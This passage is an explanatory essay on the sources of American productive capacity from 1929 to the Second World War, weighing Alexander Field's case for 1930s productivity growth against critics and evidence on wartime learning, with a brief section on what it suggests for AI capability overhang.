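# Sudden releases of unused productive capacity: the 1930s, war production and what they suggest about AI

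## Output, capacity and productivity, and the American economy from 1929 to 1948

During the Second World War the United States became the world's largest producer of armaments, after a decade in which millions of Americans could not find work. In 1940 Germany, the Soviet Union and Britain each produced more armaments than the United States. In 1942 American output was more than double Germany's, and in 1943 it roughly equaled that of Germany, the Soviet Union and Britain combined.

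The figures below give the volume of combat munitions in billions of dollars a year, at 1944 American prices. They are estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, who had run the economics and planning division of the War Production Board, the agency in charge of the American arms effort. Harrison (1988) reprinted them in *Resource mobilization for World War II*.

| | 1935–39 average | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
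|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for factories able to build 50,000 planes, a request that struck people as far-fetched, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). In 1944 American plants delivered 96,359. Over the same four years the number of unemployed fell from 8.12 million to 670,000, according to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, a study of wartime industry and its workforce. Putting the unemployed to work explains some of the surge in production, but economists disagree about how much, and about where the rest of the capacity came from.

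### Three sources of extra output

Suppose a workshop that makes electric fans has ten machines and ten workers, but orders are so low that five of each are idle. The other five workers each work 40 hours a week and together make 100 fans a week, which takes two hours of work per fan. Then a very large order arrives, and within a couple of years the workshop is making 360 fans a week.

Some of that increase is quick and cheap. The owner calls back the five workers and uncovers the machines, and output doubles to 200, though each fan still takes two hours to make. This uses up the workshop's idle capacity, meaning workers and machines that are available but not in use. This kind of increase stops once everyone is back at work.

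The owner then copies a competitor. In the old workshop, one long shaft under the ceiling drives every machine through belts, so the machines have to stand along the shaft. Ten years ago, a factory across town put a small electric motor on each machine and arranged the machines in the order of the work. After the owner does the same, the ten workers make 300 fans in the same 400 hours. The gain comes from an existing method reaching one more firm, not from a new invention. Alexander Field's *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026) describes how American factories made the same change, replacing overhead shafts and belts with small motors and moving to single-story buildings, mostly in the 1920s, and completing the shift in the 1930s.

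The last 60 fans a week come from the experience of filling the order. After making the same fan thousands of times, the workers devise a clamp that holds four blades at once, and they waste less material and time. Economists call this learning by doing, which means that the hours or cost per unit fall as a producer makes more units. Without the order, no one there or anywhere else would have had this knowledge.

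Of the 260 additional fans, 100 came from idle capacity, 100 from a known method and 60 from new capability. The first 200 were the workshop's latent capacity, the output that existing resources and knowledge allowed but that nobody was producing. An outsider cannot work out this breakdown from the weekly total alone. Knowing the hours worked helps, because the time per fan stays at two hours when the workers return and falls only when the method improves. But separating the known method from the new capability also requires finding out when somebody first knew how to make each improvement, which is why so much of the argument about the war is about dates.

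In the real case, the big order in 1942 was for bombers and ammunition, which most of the firms involved had never made. This change in the product mix, the proportions in which an economy makes different goods, also makes it hard to compare output before and after, and skill at riveting bombers may be of little use to a firm that goes back to making fans.

### Measuring productivity

Actual output is what an economy produces, and potential output is what it could produce with its people, plant and knowledge normally employed. In a depression actual output is far below potential, and the fans that unemployed workers could be making are part of the gap. Potential can still rise during a depression. When the factory across town installs its motors, the economy can make more fans, whether or not anyone is buying them. Actual output can also exceed potential for a while if people work very long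 hours and many who would not normally take a job do so, as happened in the war.

Productivity compares output with what went into it. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to labor and capital combined, where capital means buildings and equipment. The standard way to estimate its growth is to take the growth of output and subtract the part that growth in capital and labor would account for:

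TFP growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labor growth

The weights approximate the shares of income that go to workers and the owners of capital. If each input earns roughly what it adds to production, 1 percent more hours should yield about 0.7 percent more output, and 1 percent more capital about 0.3 percent. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, used these weights for American manufacturing.

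In a hypothetical economy, output grows by 6 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and hours worked by 2 percent. Capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of the growth and labor for 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. TFP growth is the remainder, 6 − 1.2 − 1.4 = 3.4 percent. Labor productivity grows by 6 − 2 = 4 percent, which is 0.6 points faster than TFP because each worker has more equipment.

Because TFP growth is what remains after the subtraction, its meaning depends on how well everything else is measured. Field had to account for hours as well as the number of workers, because the average week in manufacturing shortened from 44.2 hours in 1929 to 40.6 in 1941. How schooling is treated also affects the result. In 1957 Robert Solow, whose work made the method famous, found that about seven-eighths of the growth in American labor productivity between 1909 and 1949 did not come from capital. Bakker,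 Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, count better-educated workers as a larger input of labor, and they attribute only 60 percent of labor productivity growth from 1899 to 1941 to TFP.

Idle capacity is the biggest problem in measuring TFP, because statisticians count all the machines a country owns, including unused ones. Suppose that in a slump output halves and hours fall by 40 percent, while the stock of machines stays the same. Measured TFP then falls by more than a quarter, even though producers know how to make everything they made before. (This calculation uses logarithms because the simple formula is only meant for small changes.) When orders return, measured TFP rises sharply again, and a reader could mistake the recovery for rapid innovation.

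### From the 1929 peak to the 1948 peak

The slump in that example is close to what happened in the Depression. The NBER, the private research body that dates American recessions, puts the peak of the 1920s boom in August 1929 and the bottom of the Depression in March 1933. Over those years manufacturing output fell by half and hours worked by about 40 percent, while the capital stock shrank only a little, according to a summary of Field's data on the economics blog Conversable Economist.

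Manufacturing output doubled during the recovery from 1933 to 1937, but about one worker in seven was still unemployed in 1937. The economy contracted again from May 1937 to June 1938. Manufacturing output then doubled a second time by 1941.

Rearmament began in the middle of this second recovery. In May 1940, with Germany advancing through western Europe, Roosevelt asked for plane factories and set up a commission to get arms contracts placed faster. Conscription followed in September, and Lend-Lease, which supplied arms and goods to Britain and other allies, began in March 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the War Production Board started work the next month.

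Munitions output then rose quickly, from more than $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, according to an early history of the mobilization quoted in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). These figures use a broader definition than the combat munitions above. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) dates the peak of the economic effort to November 1943, seven months before the Allied landings in Normandy. Plants kept producing more than $5 billion of munitions a month through 1944, even as the military cut back some programs. Demobilization brought a short recession, from February to October 1945 by the NBER's dates. The economy then grew until November 1948.

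### Why 1929, 1941 and 1948

Comparing 1933 with 1943 would mix up the changes in output, capacity and productivity that the fan workshop example was meant to separate. Economists therefore compare years at similar points in the business cycle, preferably peaks, when few people and machines are idle. The years 1929 and 1948 are easy to compare in this way because unemployment was low in both, at 3.2 percent and 3.8 percent, and demobilization was largely over by 1948.

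It is harder to determine how much the Depression years contributed and how much the war did. That requires a year that divides them, and the NBER's business cycle dates don't provide a good one. The NBER lists a peak in May 1937, but its peaks mark only the month in which an expansion ended, and unemployment averaged 14.3 percent that year. Its next peak is February 1945, when the country was still making arms on an enormous scale.

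Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, chose 1941 as the end year for measuring productivity growth after 1929. He ruled out 1940 because unemployment was 14.6 percent, slightly worse than in 1937. In 1941 it was 9.9 percent, or about 6 percent by the count of the economist Michael Darby, who treated people on government relief jobs as employed. In the same underlying data, moving the end year from 1937 to 1941 raises TFP growth after 1929 from 1.6 to 2.27 percent a year.

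Field can use 1941 in this way only if it was still, economically, a year of peace, and he argues that it was. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the government had spent barely 5 percent of its total defense spending for 1940 to 1945, adjusted for inflation. American firms had finished only 1 in 12 of the more than 300,000 aircraft they built in those years, and these were not the largest or most expensive. The armed forces had 1.6 million members in 1941, against more than 12 million in 1945. Apart from machine tools, the government rationed little or nothing. Field accepts that defense orders put people back to work in 1941, which makes the year a better match for 1929. But he denies that private industry had already learned anything from war production, since the lessons would have had to spread from a handful of defense plants to the rest of the economy almost at once.

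He seems clearly right on that last point. The claim that rearmament left civilian business undisturbed is a little too strong for late 1941. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe a system of priority ratings for contracts that was already breaking down by November because officials gave nearly everything the top rating. The government also restricted nonessential building from October 9. But such frictions, like the remaining unemployment, would lower measured productivity in 1941. That would make the gains since 1929 look smaller than they were and the gains from 1941 to 1948 look larger, which would bias the figures against Field's case. They would be biased in his favor only if factories worked their machines harder in 1941 than in 1929 or 1948, which is possible in industries with early defense orders.

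The effects of the war are hard to measure from the years between 1941 and 1948. Controls held down prices, and in 1944 about 40 percent of manufacturing went into munitions, which had no ordinary buyers and so no market price to show what they were worth.

The most prominent dissenter is Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist who published a long history of American growth in 2016. Gordon had earlier measured growth from 1928 to 1950, an interval that includes both the Depression and the war and so cannot separate their effects. In the 2016 book, as Field reports it, he accepts that productivity made at least moderate progress between 1929 and 1941, but holds that it rose much faster during the war and stayed high afterward because "people do not forget" what they have learned. He thus disagrees with Field mainly about what happened after 1941, and much less about the choice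 of that year. Bakker and colleagues also think 1941 is a reasonable choice, but they object to the ranking Field bases on it because, with their fuller measure of labor, TFP grew more slowly from 1929 to 1941 than in the 1950s and 1960s.

### The interest for forecasters of AI

*How fast could robot production scale up*, from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, treats the American mobilization as an example of a demand shock, a sudden and large change in how much buyers want. In the most comparable historical cases, which also include drone production during the war in Ukraine, such shocks sped up the growth of production by 1.4 to 2.2 times. The 1940s are also relevant to AI software because capability may again be running ahead of use. AI systems may already be able to do a good deal more than people ask of them, a gap that forecasters call a capability overhang. If so, most firms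 today resemble the fan workshop before it copied its competitor's motors, and output could rise a long way without any new invention, as fast as firms can rearrange their work. The American surge is a good precedent for that only if known but little-used methods supplied much of it. It is a much weaker precedent if the surge came mainly from putting 8 million unemployed people back to work, or from skills that arose in the war plants themselves.

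## The case that the 1930s built the capacity the war used

Alexander Field argues that the American economy could produce far more in 1941 than in 1929, and that this is a large part of why the country could arm itself and its allies so quickly. On his account, war orders drew on capacity that had grown, mostly unnoticed, during the worst depression in American history. He made the argument in his 2003 paper, expanded it in his 2011 book *A Great Leap Forward*, and restated it in his 2026 magazine article.

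### Twelve years without extra inputs

The private nonfarm economy, which makes up about three-quarters of GDP, used about as many hours of labor in 1941 as in 1929. The stock of private buildings and equipment was also about the same size, as Field reports in *Economic Growth and Recovery in the United States, 1919-1941* (2013). Yet inflation-adjusted output was 33 to 40 percent higher, according to a Hoover Institution review of Field's 2011 book. The lower figure values every year's goods at 1929 prices, and the higher one updates the prices each year.

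A rise of 33 percent over twelve years is 2.4 percent a year, and a rise of 40 percent is 2.8 percent a year. Capital and labor were both roughly unchanged, so nearly all the growth in output counts as TFP growth. The weights of 0.3 and 0.7 in the TFP formula, a common subject of dispute, therefore hardly matter. Field's own 2013 TFP figures are slightly lower, at 2.3 to 2.5 percent, partly because he allows for some movement of workers into better-paid industries.

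Output growth at that pace is ordinary, since the American economy has grown by a little over 3 percent a year since the Civil War. In most periods a good part of that growth came from more people working with more equipment, but in the 1930s almost none of it did. John Kendrick, whose 1961 book supplied the standard figures for these years, estimated that TFP in the private nonfarm economy grew by 2.02 percent a year from 1919 to 1929 and by 2.31 percent from 1929 to 1941. Field points out that Solow's 1957 article contains an even larger jump, from 0.78 to 2.36 percent, which readers had overlooked because they were interested in the four decades as a whole. Based on these figures, Field called 1929 to 1941 the most technologically progressive period of its length in American history.

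### Where the gains came from

The 2026 article lists three main sources: the electric factory, industrial research and public works. Of these, the electric factory is the clearest case of a known method spreading to more firms. Belts and shafts lose more energy to friction the farther they carry power, so nineteenth-century builders stacked four or five floors close around one steam engine or water wheel. Small electric motors made that design unnecessary. Cadillac moved drive train production from four floors to one in 1933, and Packard halved its floor space per car in 1934, which emptied an entire building. Textile firms put their machines in a line and changed how they moved materials, and their productivity rose quickly even though spinning and weaving technology barely changed.

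But electric motors already supplied about 74 percent of the mechanical power in American factories by 1929. Manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s and at a little over half that rate from 1929 to 1941. Bakker and colleagues compared 19 manufacturing industries and found that those adding motor power fastest in the 1920s also had the largest acceleration in TFP. They found no such relationship for the 1930s. So the last conversions to electric motors help explain why manufacturing kept improving, but something else must explain why productivity in the whole economy grew faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s.

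Part of that capacity was industrial research. American manufacturers employed 6,274 people in research and development in 1927, 10,918 in 1933, when a quarter of the labor force was out of work, and 27,777 in 1940. Companies founded an average of 73 laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936, compared with 66 a year in the decade before. DuPont hired the chemist Wallace Carothers away from Harvard in 1928, and his group produced nylon and the synthetic rubber neoprene. DuPont put nylon stockings on sale in May 1940 and sold 63 million pairs in the first year.

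Much of the progress in industry was less visible and quite cheap. In the 1920s, refiners had to clean their petroleum-cracking units every four or five days, but better instruments later let them run the units for a month or two between cleanings. Power companies used the steam from high-pressure boilers to heat low-pressure ones, which raised capacity by 40 to 90 percent without more fuel or labor. Chemical treatment made wooden railroad ties last twenty years instead of eight. Improvements like these explain how output could rise while the capital stock did not grow, since firms kept replacing old equipment with better equipment. Carmakers, for instance, built 33.3 million cars from 1930 to 1941, enough to replace every car on the road in 1929 and add millions more.

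State and federal officials agreed on a map of national highways in November 1926, and the network was complete by 1941. The stock of streets and highways grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, even as private construction collapsed. Public works of the 1930s also included the Golden Gate Bridge, the Lincoln Tunnel, the Hoover and Grand Coulee dams, and hundreds of municipal airports.

Since the TFP formula counts only private capital, the hours that a paved road saves a trucker show up as higher productivity. Some of the growth Field measures is therefore a return on public investment rather than new knowledge, though the amount is probably small. Streets and highways were worth 6.5 percent as much as private capital in 1929 and 10.7 percent in 1941. Including them would add about 4 percentage points to the growth of the capital stock over those twelve years and take roughly 0.1 points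 a year off TFP growth. Field thinks the roads mattered more than their cost suggests because each new stretch made the rest of the network more useful.

Railroads show how these changes worked together. Snow and mud had closed many country roads for much of the year, so railroads had too few freight cars for four months and many idle ones for the other eight. Better roads evened out the traffic. The railroads had also lost access to cheap long-term loans, and by the middle of the decade companies owning more than a third of the track were in receivership. Unable to solve problems by spending, they agreed on procedures that let a freight car cross onto a competitor's line and pick up a load for the trip home. They cut their employees, locomotives and cars by a quarter to a third each, but carried slightly more freight in 1941 than in 1929. These changes helped them perform much better in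 the Second World War than in the First, when the government had taken them over. Field also credits geography, because a war on two oceans filled the trains in both directions.

Wholesale and retail trade gained from the same roads and trucks. Bakker and colleagues, who cover 38 industries, estimate that trade contributed 0.49 points of the economy's annual TFP growth from 1929 to 1941, over a quarter of the total and far more than any other industry. Electric utilities were among the fastest to improve. The evidence for communications is less impressive. Kendrick estimates that TFP in the telephone industry grew 2.0 percent a year, up from 1.6 percent in the 1920s. Bakker and colleagues find only 1.4 percent, because telephone companies upgraded their workforce faster than any other industry.

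### Survivors in the car industry

Average productivity can also rise without anyone learning anything. Suppose one plant makes ten cars a year per worker and another, with the same number of workers, makes six. The average is eight. If the weaker plant shuts, the average rises to ten, even though workers in the stronger plant produce no more than before.

Bresnahan and Raff (1991), in *Intra-Industry Heterogeneity and the Great Depression*, looked for this effect in the car industry, where the number of plants fell 42 percent from 1929 to 1933. They used census returns for individual plants, taken every two years from 1929 to 1935, which they later published as *United States Census of Manufactures, Motor Vehicle and Textile Industry Plants* (2011). The plants that closed differed from those that stayed open, and the closures substantially changed the industry's average productivity. More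 surprisingly, production did not shift toward the surviving plants with lower costs.

Field accepts that closures helped but doesn't think they were the main cause, because firms would bring much of the weaker capacity back as demand recovered, and by 1941 demand largely had. He gives a similar answer to the labor historian Claudia Goldin, who suggested that output per hour rose because employers laid off their less skilled workers. That could explain a rise in 1933 but little of the gain by 1941, when most of those workers had jobs again. By contrast, Bakker and colleagues think the slump drove many inefficient car plants out for good. The plant data end in 1935, so they can't show how much of the effect lasted until the war. The breadth of the gains favors Field, though, since plant closures can't explain why railroad ties lasted longer or freight cars were better filled.

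### How a depression hides rising capacity

A manufacturer who learns to make the same goods in fewer hours can sell more or employ fewer people, and is more likely to employ fewer when customers are not buying. Miguel Morin studied this in the concrete industry, which suits the question because concrete is seldom shipped far, so each plant depends on local demand. Where electricity became cheaper, producers used more electrical equipment and fewer workers, and their output did not change. The effect was stronger in counties where the Depression was worse, and people living there would have seen the technical advance as a rise in unemployment.

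The same thing can happen to a whole economy. American output fell by more than 27 percent between 1929 and 1933. If potential output grew steadily at 2.4 percent a year, it was 10 percent higher in 1933 than in 1929, and actual output was about a third below it. By 1937, an economy that had only returned to its 1929 output would still have been 17 percent short. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows the path of potential output from year to year, but it shows why returning to 1929 output did not mean returning to full employment. Field blames the slump and the slow recovery mainly on weak demand, not on factories or people losing the ability to produce.

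Economists began to see the size of the gap between actual and potential output only after Pearl Harbor, when war planners, particularly Simon Kuznets, worked out how many weapons and civilian goods the country could make at the same time. Government spending closed the gap in 1942.

The improvements of the 1930s also do not by themselves explain how munitions output more than quadrupled between 1941 and 1942. In 1941, output was already at least a third above its 1929 level, so much of the new capacity was in use before the United States entered the war. Only the last of the unemployment and whatever slack firms still had remained. The improvements did give the country a higher starting point, since each hour of work and each machine produced far more than in 1929.

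### The stock of half-used techniques

Field also argues that, besides putting new methods to work, Americans in the 1930s built up a stock of inventions they had barely begun to use, and that these supplied much of the productivity growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Television is his best example. Philo Farnsworth developed it with venture capital from San Francisco, and the electronics company RCA showed it to the public at the New York World's Fair of 1939–40. The war interrupted production, and Americans did not buy sets in large numbers until the late 1940s.

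The armed forces had an immediate need for the Douglas DC-3 airliner of 1936. More than 10,000 of the 16,000 or so ever built were C-47s, a military version with a stronger floor and cargo doors. According to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whom Field cites, every American aircraft that saw major service in the war was already substantially designed by December 1941. This supports the idea that the war drew on existing knowledge, though having a design for a bomber is far from having a factory that can produce it in quantity.

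The suburb is a less obvious example. In the 1930s, federal housing officials developed layouts of streets and houses for families with cars, and local zoning authorities helped spread the designs after the war. Some consumer products had already begun to spread before the war. Perhaps 3 percent of households had a mechanical refrigerator at the end of the 1920s. By 1940, 44 percent did, but only 15 percent of farm households, so sales still had plenty of room to grow.

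Each of these examples is persuasive, but it is much harder to measure how much they contributed to postwar growth. Field's figures for the 1930s cannot show this, because by definition they exclude techniques that nobody was using yet. There is some support in historians' counts of major innovations, several of which peak in the 1930s. But inventions also need years of further development, and the laboratories of the 1950s deserve some of the credit for developing nylon and television.

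Field also does not recommend depressions as a way to promote technology. He attributes most of the coincidence of depression and technical progress to luck, since chemistry, aviation and electrical engineering all had promising lines of work under way when the slump began. "With or without the depression," he writes, "Wallace Carothers would have invented nylon." The railroads are his main example of hardship forcing lasting improvements.

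### Counting better-educated workers

The most serious challenge to Field's calculation is about how it measures labor. It treats an hour of work in 1941 as nearly the same input as an hour in 1929, but workers in 1941 were better educated. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 in high school rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938. As these students took jobs, employers got more skilled labor from the same number of hours.

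Suppose a town has 100 workers, of whom 20 finished high school and earn $1.25 an hour while the others earn $1. If pay reflects what people produce, the graduates count as 25 workers and the town has the equivalent of 105. Twelve years later the town still has 100 workers, but 40 are graduates, so it has the equivalent of 110. Labor input has grown by nearly 5 percent although hours have not changed. With a weight of 0.7 on labor, this raises output by a little over 3 percent, which would be attributed to TFP if labor were measured only in hours.

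Kendrick made part of this adjustment. He gave more weight to better-paid occupations and industries, so his figures reflected the gain when a farmhand became a machinist, but not when a machinist was replaced by one with more schooling. Bakker and colleagues used the 1940 census to estimate the schooling of workers in earlier censuses, then grouped workers by education, age, sex and industry and weighted each group by its 1940 pay. They made a similar correction to capital. Equipment wears out faster than buildings, so it has to earn more each year to justify its cost. They therefore counted a shift from buildings to equipment as an increase in capital, even if the total value stayed the same.

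The table shows how this changes the explanation of growth from 1929 to 1941 in the private domestic economy, which includes farming. The contributions are in percentage points a year.

| | Kendrick | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| From more or different capital | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| From a better-qualified workforce | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| From TFP | 2.27 | 1.86 |

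The adjustment moves part of the growth in output per hour from TFP to labor and capital, so the total is the same in both columns, but it changes how the 1930s rank in TFP growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official productivity figures, uses comparable methods for the years after 1948. By those methods, TFP grew by 1.98 percent a year from 1948 to 1960 and by 2.21 percent a year from 1960 to 1973, so the 1930s no longer rank first.

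This criticism should persuade more than methodological purists, because Field's 2013 table measures the two periods inconsistently. It joins his own estimates for 1929–41 to the Bureau's for the years after 1948, and Kendrick's method gives higher TFP figures than the Bureau's in every period. Field's one reasonable defense is that he excludes farming, which lowers the postwar figures. His table has nonfarm TFP growing by 1.88 percent a year from 1948 to 1973. But excluding farming from the estimates by Bakker and colleagues also lowers the 1929–41 figure, to about 1.8 percent, which nearly closes the gap and leaves the postwar period slightly ahead.

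### Corrections for the slump

Field also restores the record by adjusting for unemployment. Unemployment in 1941 was still well above its 1929 and 1948 levels, so idle machines would have held down measured TFP that year. He estimated from past business cycles that each percentage point of unemployment lowers TFP by a little under 1 percent. At full employment, TFP in 1941 would have been about 5 percent higher, which adds 0.43 percentage points to annual growth over the twelve years. Combined with the output figures that update prices each year, this gives annual growth of 2.97 percent, the source of the "almost 3 percent" in the 2026 article.

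Bakker and colleagues reject the correction. If people on government relief jobs count as employed, the same method adds only 0.17 points. They doubt even this much is justified, because the economy already showed signs of running at its limit. Hourly pay in manufacturing rose by 10.6 percent in 1941 and consumer prices by 5 percent. Excluding relief workers, a third of the unemployed in 1940 had long been out of work and did little to hold wages down. Bakker and colleagues also cite Robert Inklaar and two colleagues, who separated changes in technology from changes in how hard manufacturers worked their plants. In that study, idle capacity badly distorted measured TFP between 1929 and 1937, but the distortion had disappeared by the eve of the war.

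Bordo and Evans (1995), in *Labor productivity during the Great Depression*, found that output per hour rose in several manufacturing industries as production fell between 1929 and 1933. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers kept workers on with little to do. It is weaker evidence against Field's correction, which depends mainly on idle machines, because a firm can get more from each hour of work while half its equipment is unused.

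Other choices also affect the result. Robert Gordon argues that firms in the 1930s kept old machines running longer than the official statistics assume, which would mean they had more capital and slower TFP growth. Field replies that a machine held together with "chewing gum and baling wire" does less work than a new one, and nobody has direct evidence on when firms scrapped their equipment. Bakker and colleagues estimate how each change would affect their figure of 1.86 percent. Their numbers for the first three changes come from the nonfarm economy, so the totals are approximate.

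| Change in method | Effect, points a year | TFP growth, 1929–41 |
|---|---|---|
| Field's correction for unemployment | +0.43 | 2.29 |
| The same, with relief workers counted as employed | +0.17 | 2.03 |
| Output at prices updated each year | +0.23 | 2.09 |
| Gordon's longer-lived machines | −0.18 | 1.68 |

Bakker and colleagues conclude that only Field's full correction would return the 1930s to first place. That is true when each change is made alone, but the smaller unemployment correction and the updated prices together would put the 1930s at 2.26 percent, just above the 2.21 percent of 1960–73. They also argue against the updated prices, because that method can accumulate errors when prices swing as violently as they did in the 1930s. Still, the ranking depends on differences of a few tenths of a percentage point, and reasonable choices of method can change the figures by about as much.

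Field does not seem to have answered them in print, although they thank him for comments on an earlier draft. No title on the publication list in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) looks like a reply. His 2025 essay on the war does not adjust for the quality of labor in manufacturing, and in his 2026 article he repeats that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century. His critics have become a little more cautious. In their 2017 working paper they said that they rejected his claim, but in the 2019 published version they call it "unlikely" that the 1930s had the century's highest TFP growth.

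Whether TFP grew at a record rate in the 1930s matters less for war production than how much it grew. It rose 1.86 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, or 25 percent in total, so the country could produce a quarter more with the same labor and capital, even after allowing for its better-educated workers. That growth was faster than in any earlier period Bakker and colleagues measured, including the 1920s, and it was spread across much of the economy. The additional schooling also added to capacity in 1941, but it came from years of investment in education, not from existing methods that firms had yet to adopt. TFP grew faster still after 1948, so the 1930s do not hold the record Field claimed for them. That later growth is also roughly what his other claim would predict, since a country with many half-used techniques should improve quickly once it can put them to work.

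## The case that the war itself created new capacity

Many economists credit the war with much of the productive capacity that Field traces to the 1930s. They argue that war orders forced American firms to learn to produce on an enormous scale, and that the firms kept what they had learned after the orders stopped. The timing offers some support for this view. Idle workers were already becoming scarce when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, yet munitions output surged for two more years while the cost of each plane and ship fell.

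Robert Gordon makes the fullest recent case in his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. In passages that Field quotes, Gordon calls the evidence for a wartime "economic miracle" "overwhelming." Intense demand led firms to look for faster methods, and the government paid for new factories and machine tools, which private firms ran. Workers and managers also improved with practice, above all in the shipyards. Gordon believes that "the shipyard example can be generalized to the entire manufacturing sector," because every part of the sector had made military equipment or components. After the war, firms used their wartime methods to meet a surge in civilian orders.

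William Baumol made a weaker version of the claim in 1986. He also saw a leap in productivity during and just after the war, but suggested that firms were using ideas that had piled up during the Depression, which is close to Field's picture of half-used techniques. Gordon's version holds only if the war produced knowledge that firms would otherwise have lacked and that was useful for making civilian goods.

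### The learning curve

The main evidence that people learned by producing comes from a regularity that engineers noticed before the war. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published data showing that the cost of an airframe fell steadily as a plant made more of them. Wright was careful not to call this a learning curve, according to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, but the name stuck. The usual formula is

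unit hours = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of units the plant has made so far, a is the hours the first unit took, and b sets how fast the hours fall. Each doubling of N cuts the hours by the same percentage. In aircraft assembly the cut was about 20 percent, as Hirschmann (1964) explains, so the eighth plane took 80 percent of the hours of the fourth, and the hundredth 80 percent of the hours of the fiftieth. For a 20 percent cut, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, which makes b about 0.32.

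If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the formula gives the following figures.

| Plane | Hours |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 80,000 |
| 4th | 64,000 |
| 8th | 51,200 |
| 100th | 22,700 |
| 1,000th | 10,800 |

A plant with a million hours of labor a month could build ten planes if each took as many hours as the first, and more than ninety if each took as many as the thousandth. The gains slow as more planes are built. After the thousandth, cutting the hours per plane by another fifth would take a thousand more planes.

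Much of the early research on the curve came from the US Air Force, which wanted to forecast what planes would cost, and Wright ran American aircraft production during the war. If the curve describes cause and effect, a government can create capacity by placing orders. But the curve's fit to the data does not show why the hours fell.

### What the shipyards learned

Gordon's favorite example is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers to a standard design. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in hours per ship to learning by workers and yards. Peter Thompson later collected National Archives records on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn* (Thompson 1997), a draft about Calship, one of the largest yards, found that output per worker rose as the yard added equipment and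 as the quality of its ships fell. Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. He attributed virtually all of the gain to equipment, lower quality, new techniques and fuller use of the yard's capacity, and almost none to learning.

Thompson (2001) was more cautious in the article he eventually published under the same title. He reported that estimates of learning change when the new data on capital are included, and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality. The article's published estimates of b range from 0.21 to 0.26, which would mean that hours per ship still fell by about 15 percent with each doubling of output.

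Only some of Thompson's findings count against Gordon. The cranes and welding equipment bought for the war were new capacity, even if nobody learned anything from them, and Gordon's argument includes government investment. But a yard that builds faster by buying more equipment is a poor model for learning across all of manufacturing. And the part of the gain that came from weaker hulls was not an increase in capacity.

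Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*, addressed a related problem. In most industries output grows at a fairly steady percentage rate, so experience increases steadily over time, and improvements that would have come anyway, such as a technique borrowed from another industry, look like results of experience. Lower costs can also bring in more customers, which makes experience partly a result of falling costs. War production largely avoids both problems, because battlefield needs drove demand, and output rose steeply and then leveled off or fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September, and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed for each car kept falling.

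Lafond and his colleagues analyzed 152 monthly series on labor productivity, along with cost data on more than 500 military products, and concluded that experience and the passage of time explained roughly equal parts of the fall in costs. The part they attributed to experience may include new machinery and research as well as learning on the job, and the part they attributed to time may include lessons that war plants picked up from each other. Results also varied widely by product, and some products hardly became cheaper with experience. The study is therefore good evidence that war orders lowered costs, but it provides little evidence of how they did so.

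### Which plants got the orders

*Learning by Necessity* (2023), by the London School of Economics economist Ethan Ilzetzki, is the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of war orders. It covers aircraft manufacturing, which became the country's largest industry during the war. Every aircraft manufacturer had to file a detailed monthly report, which the Army Air Forces audited because most contracts reimbursed the firm's costs. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 models. Ilzetzki calls each combination of a plant and a model a production line, and there are 204 of them.

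For each line, the reports give the hours of labor that went into the last plane delivered each month, including hours on parts that other plants assembled. Ilzetzki measured capital by the floor space in use, adjusted for the number of shifts. He counted output in planes instead of dollars, which avoids having to price goods that had no ordinary market. Between January 1942 and the peak of production, hours and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold while the number of planes grew 3.5-fold, so TFP rose by more than a third. TFP rose far more when output is measured by weight, because the planes were getting bigger.

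That rise does not show that the orders caused the improvement. The lines that had built the most planes by May 1945 were already more productive 16 months earlier. Officials sent orders to plants they expected to fill them, so productive plants would have accumulated the most experience even if nobody had learned from building planes.

Ilzetzki therefore needed an instrument, a variable that tracks changes in orders unrelated to how good a particular plant was. He sorted planes into six broad types, including bombers, fighters, trainers and transports. For each production line, he used that month's output of the same type on all the other lines in the country. Officials might choose among fighter plants by their efficiency, but the number of fighters the country needed depended on the war. In August 1943, for example, American bombers attacked Schweinfurt in Germany, beyond the range of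 their fighter escorts, and 60 of the 376 bombers were lost. The raid strengthened the view that bombers needed escorts, which raised the need for fighters whether or not fighter plants were doing well.

He then estimated how much a line's output rose when national output of its type rose, and used this to predict the line's orders. Next, he checked whether lines with larger predicted increases improved faster over the following months. He allowed for lasting differences between lines and for changes that affected the whole industry in a given month.

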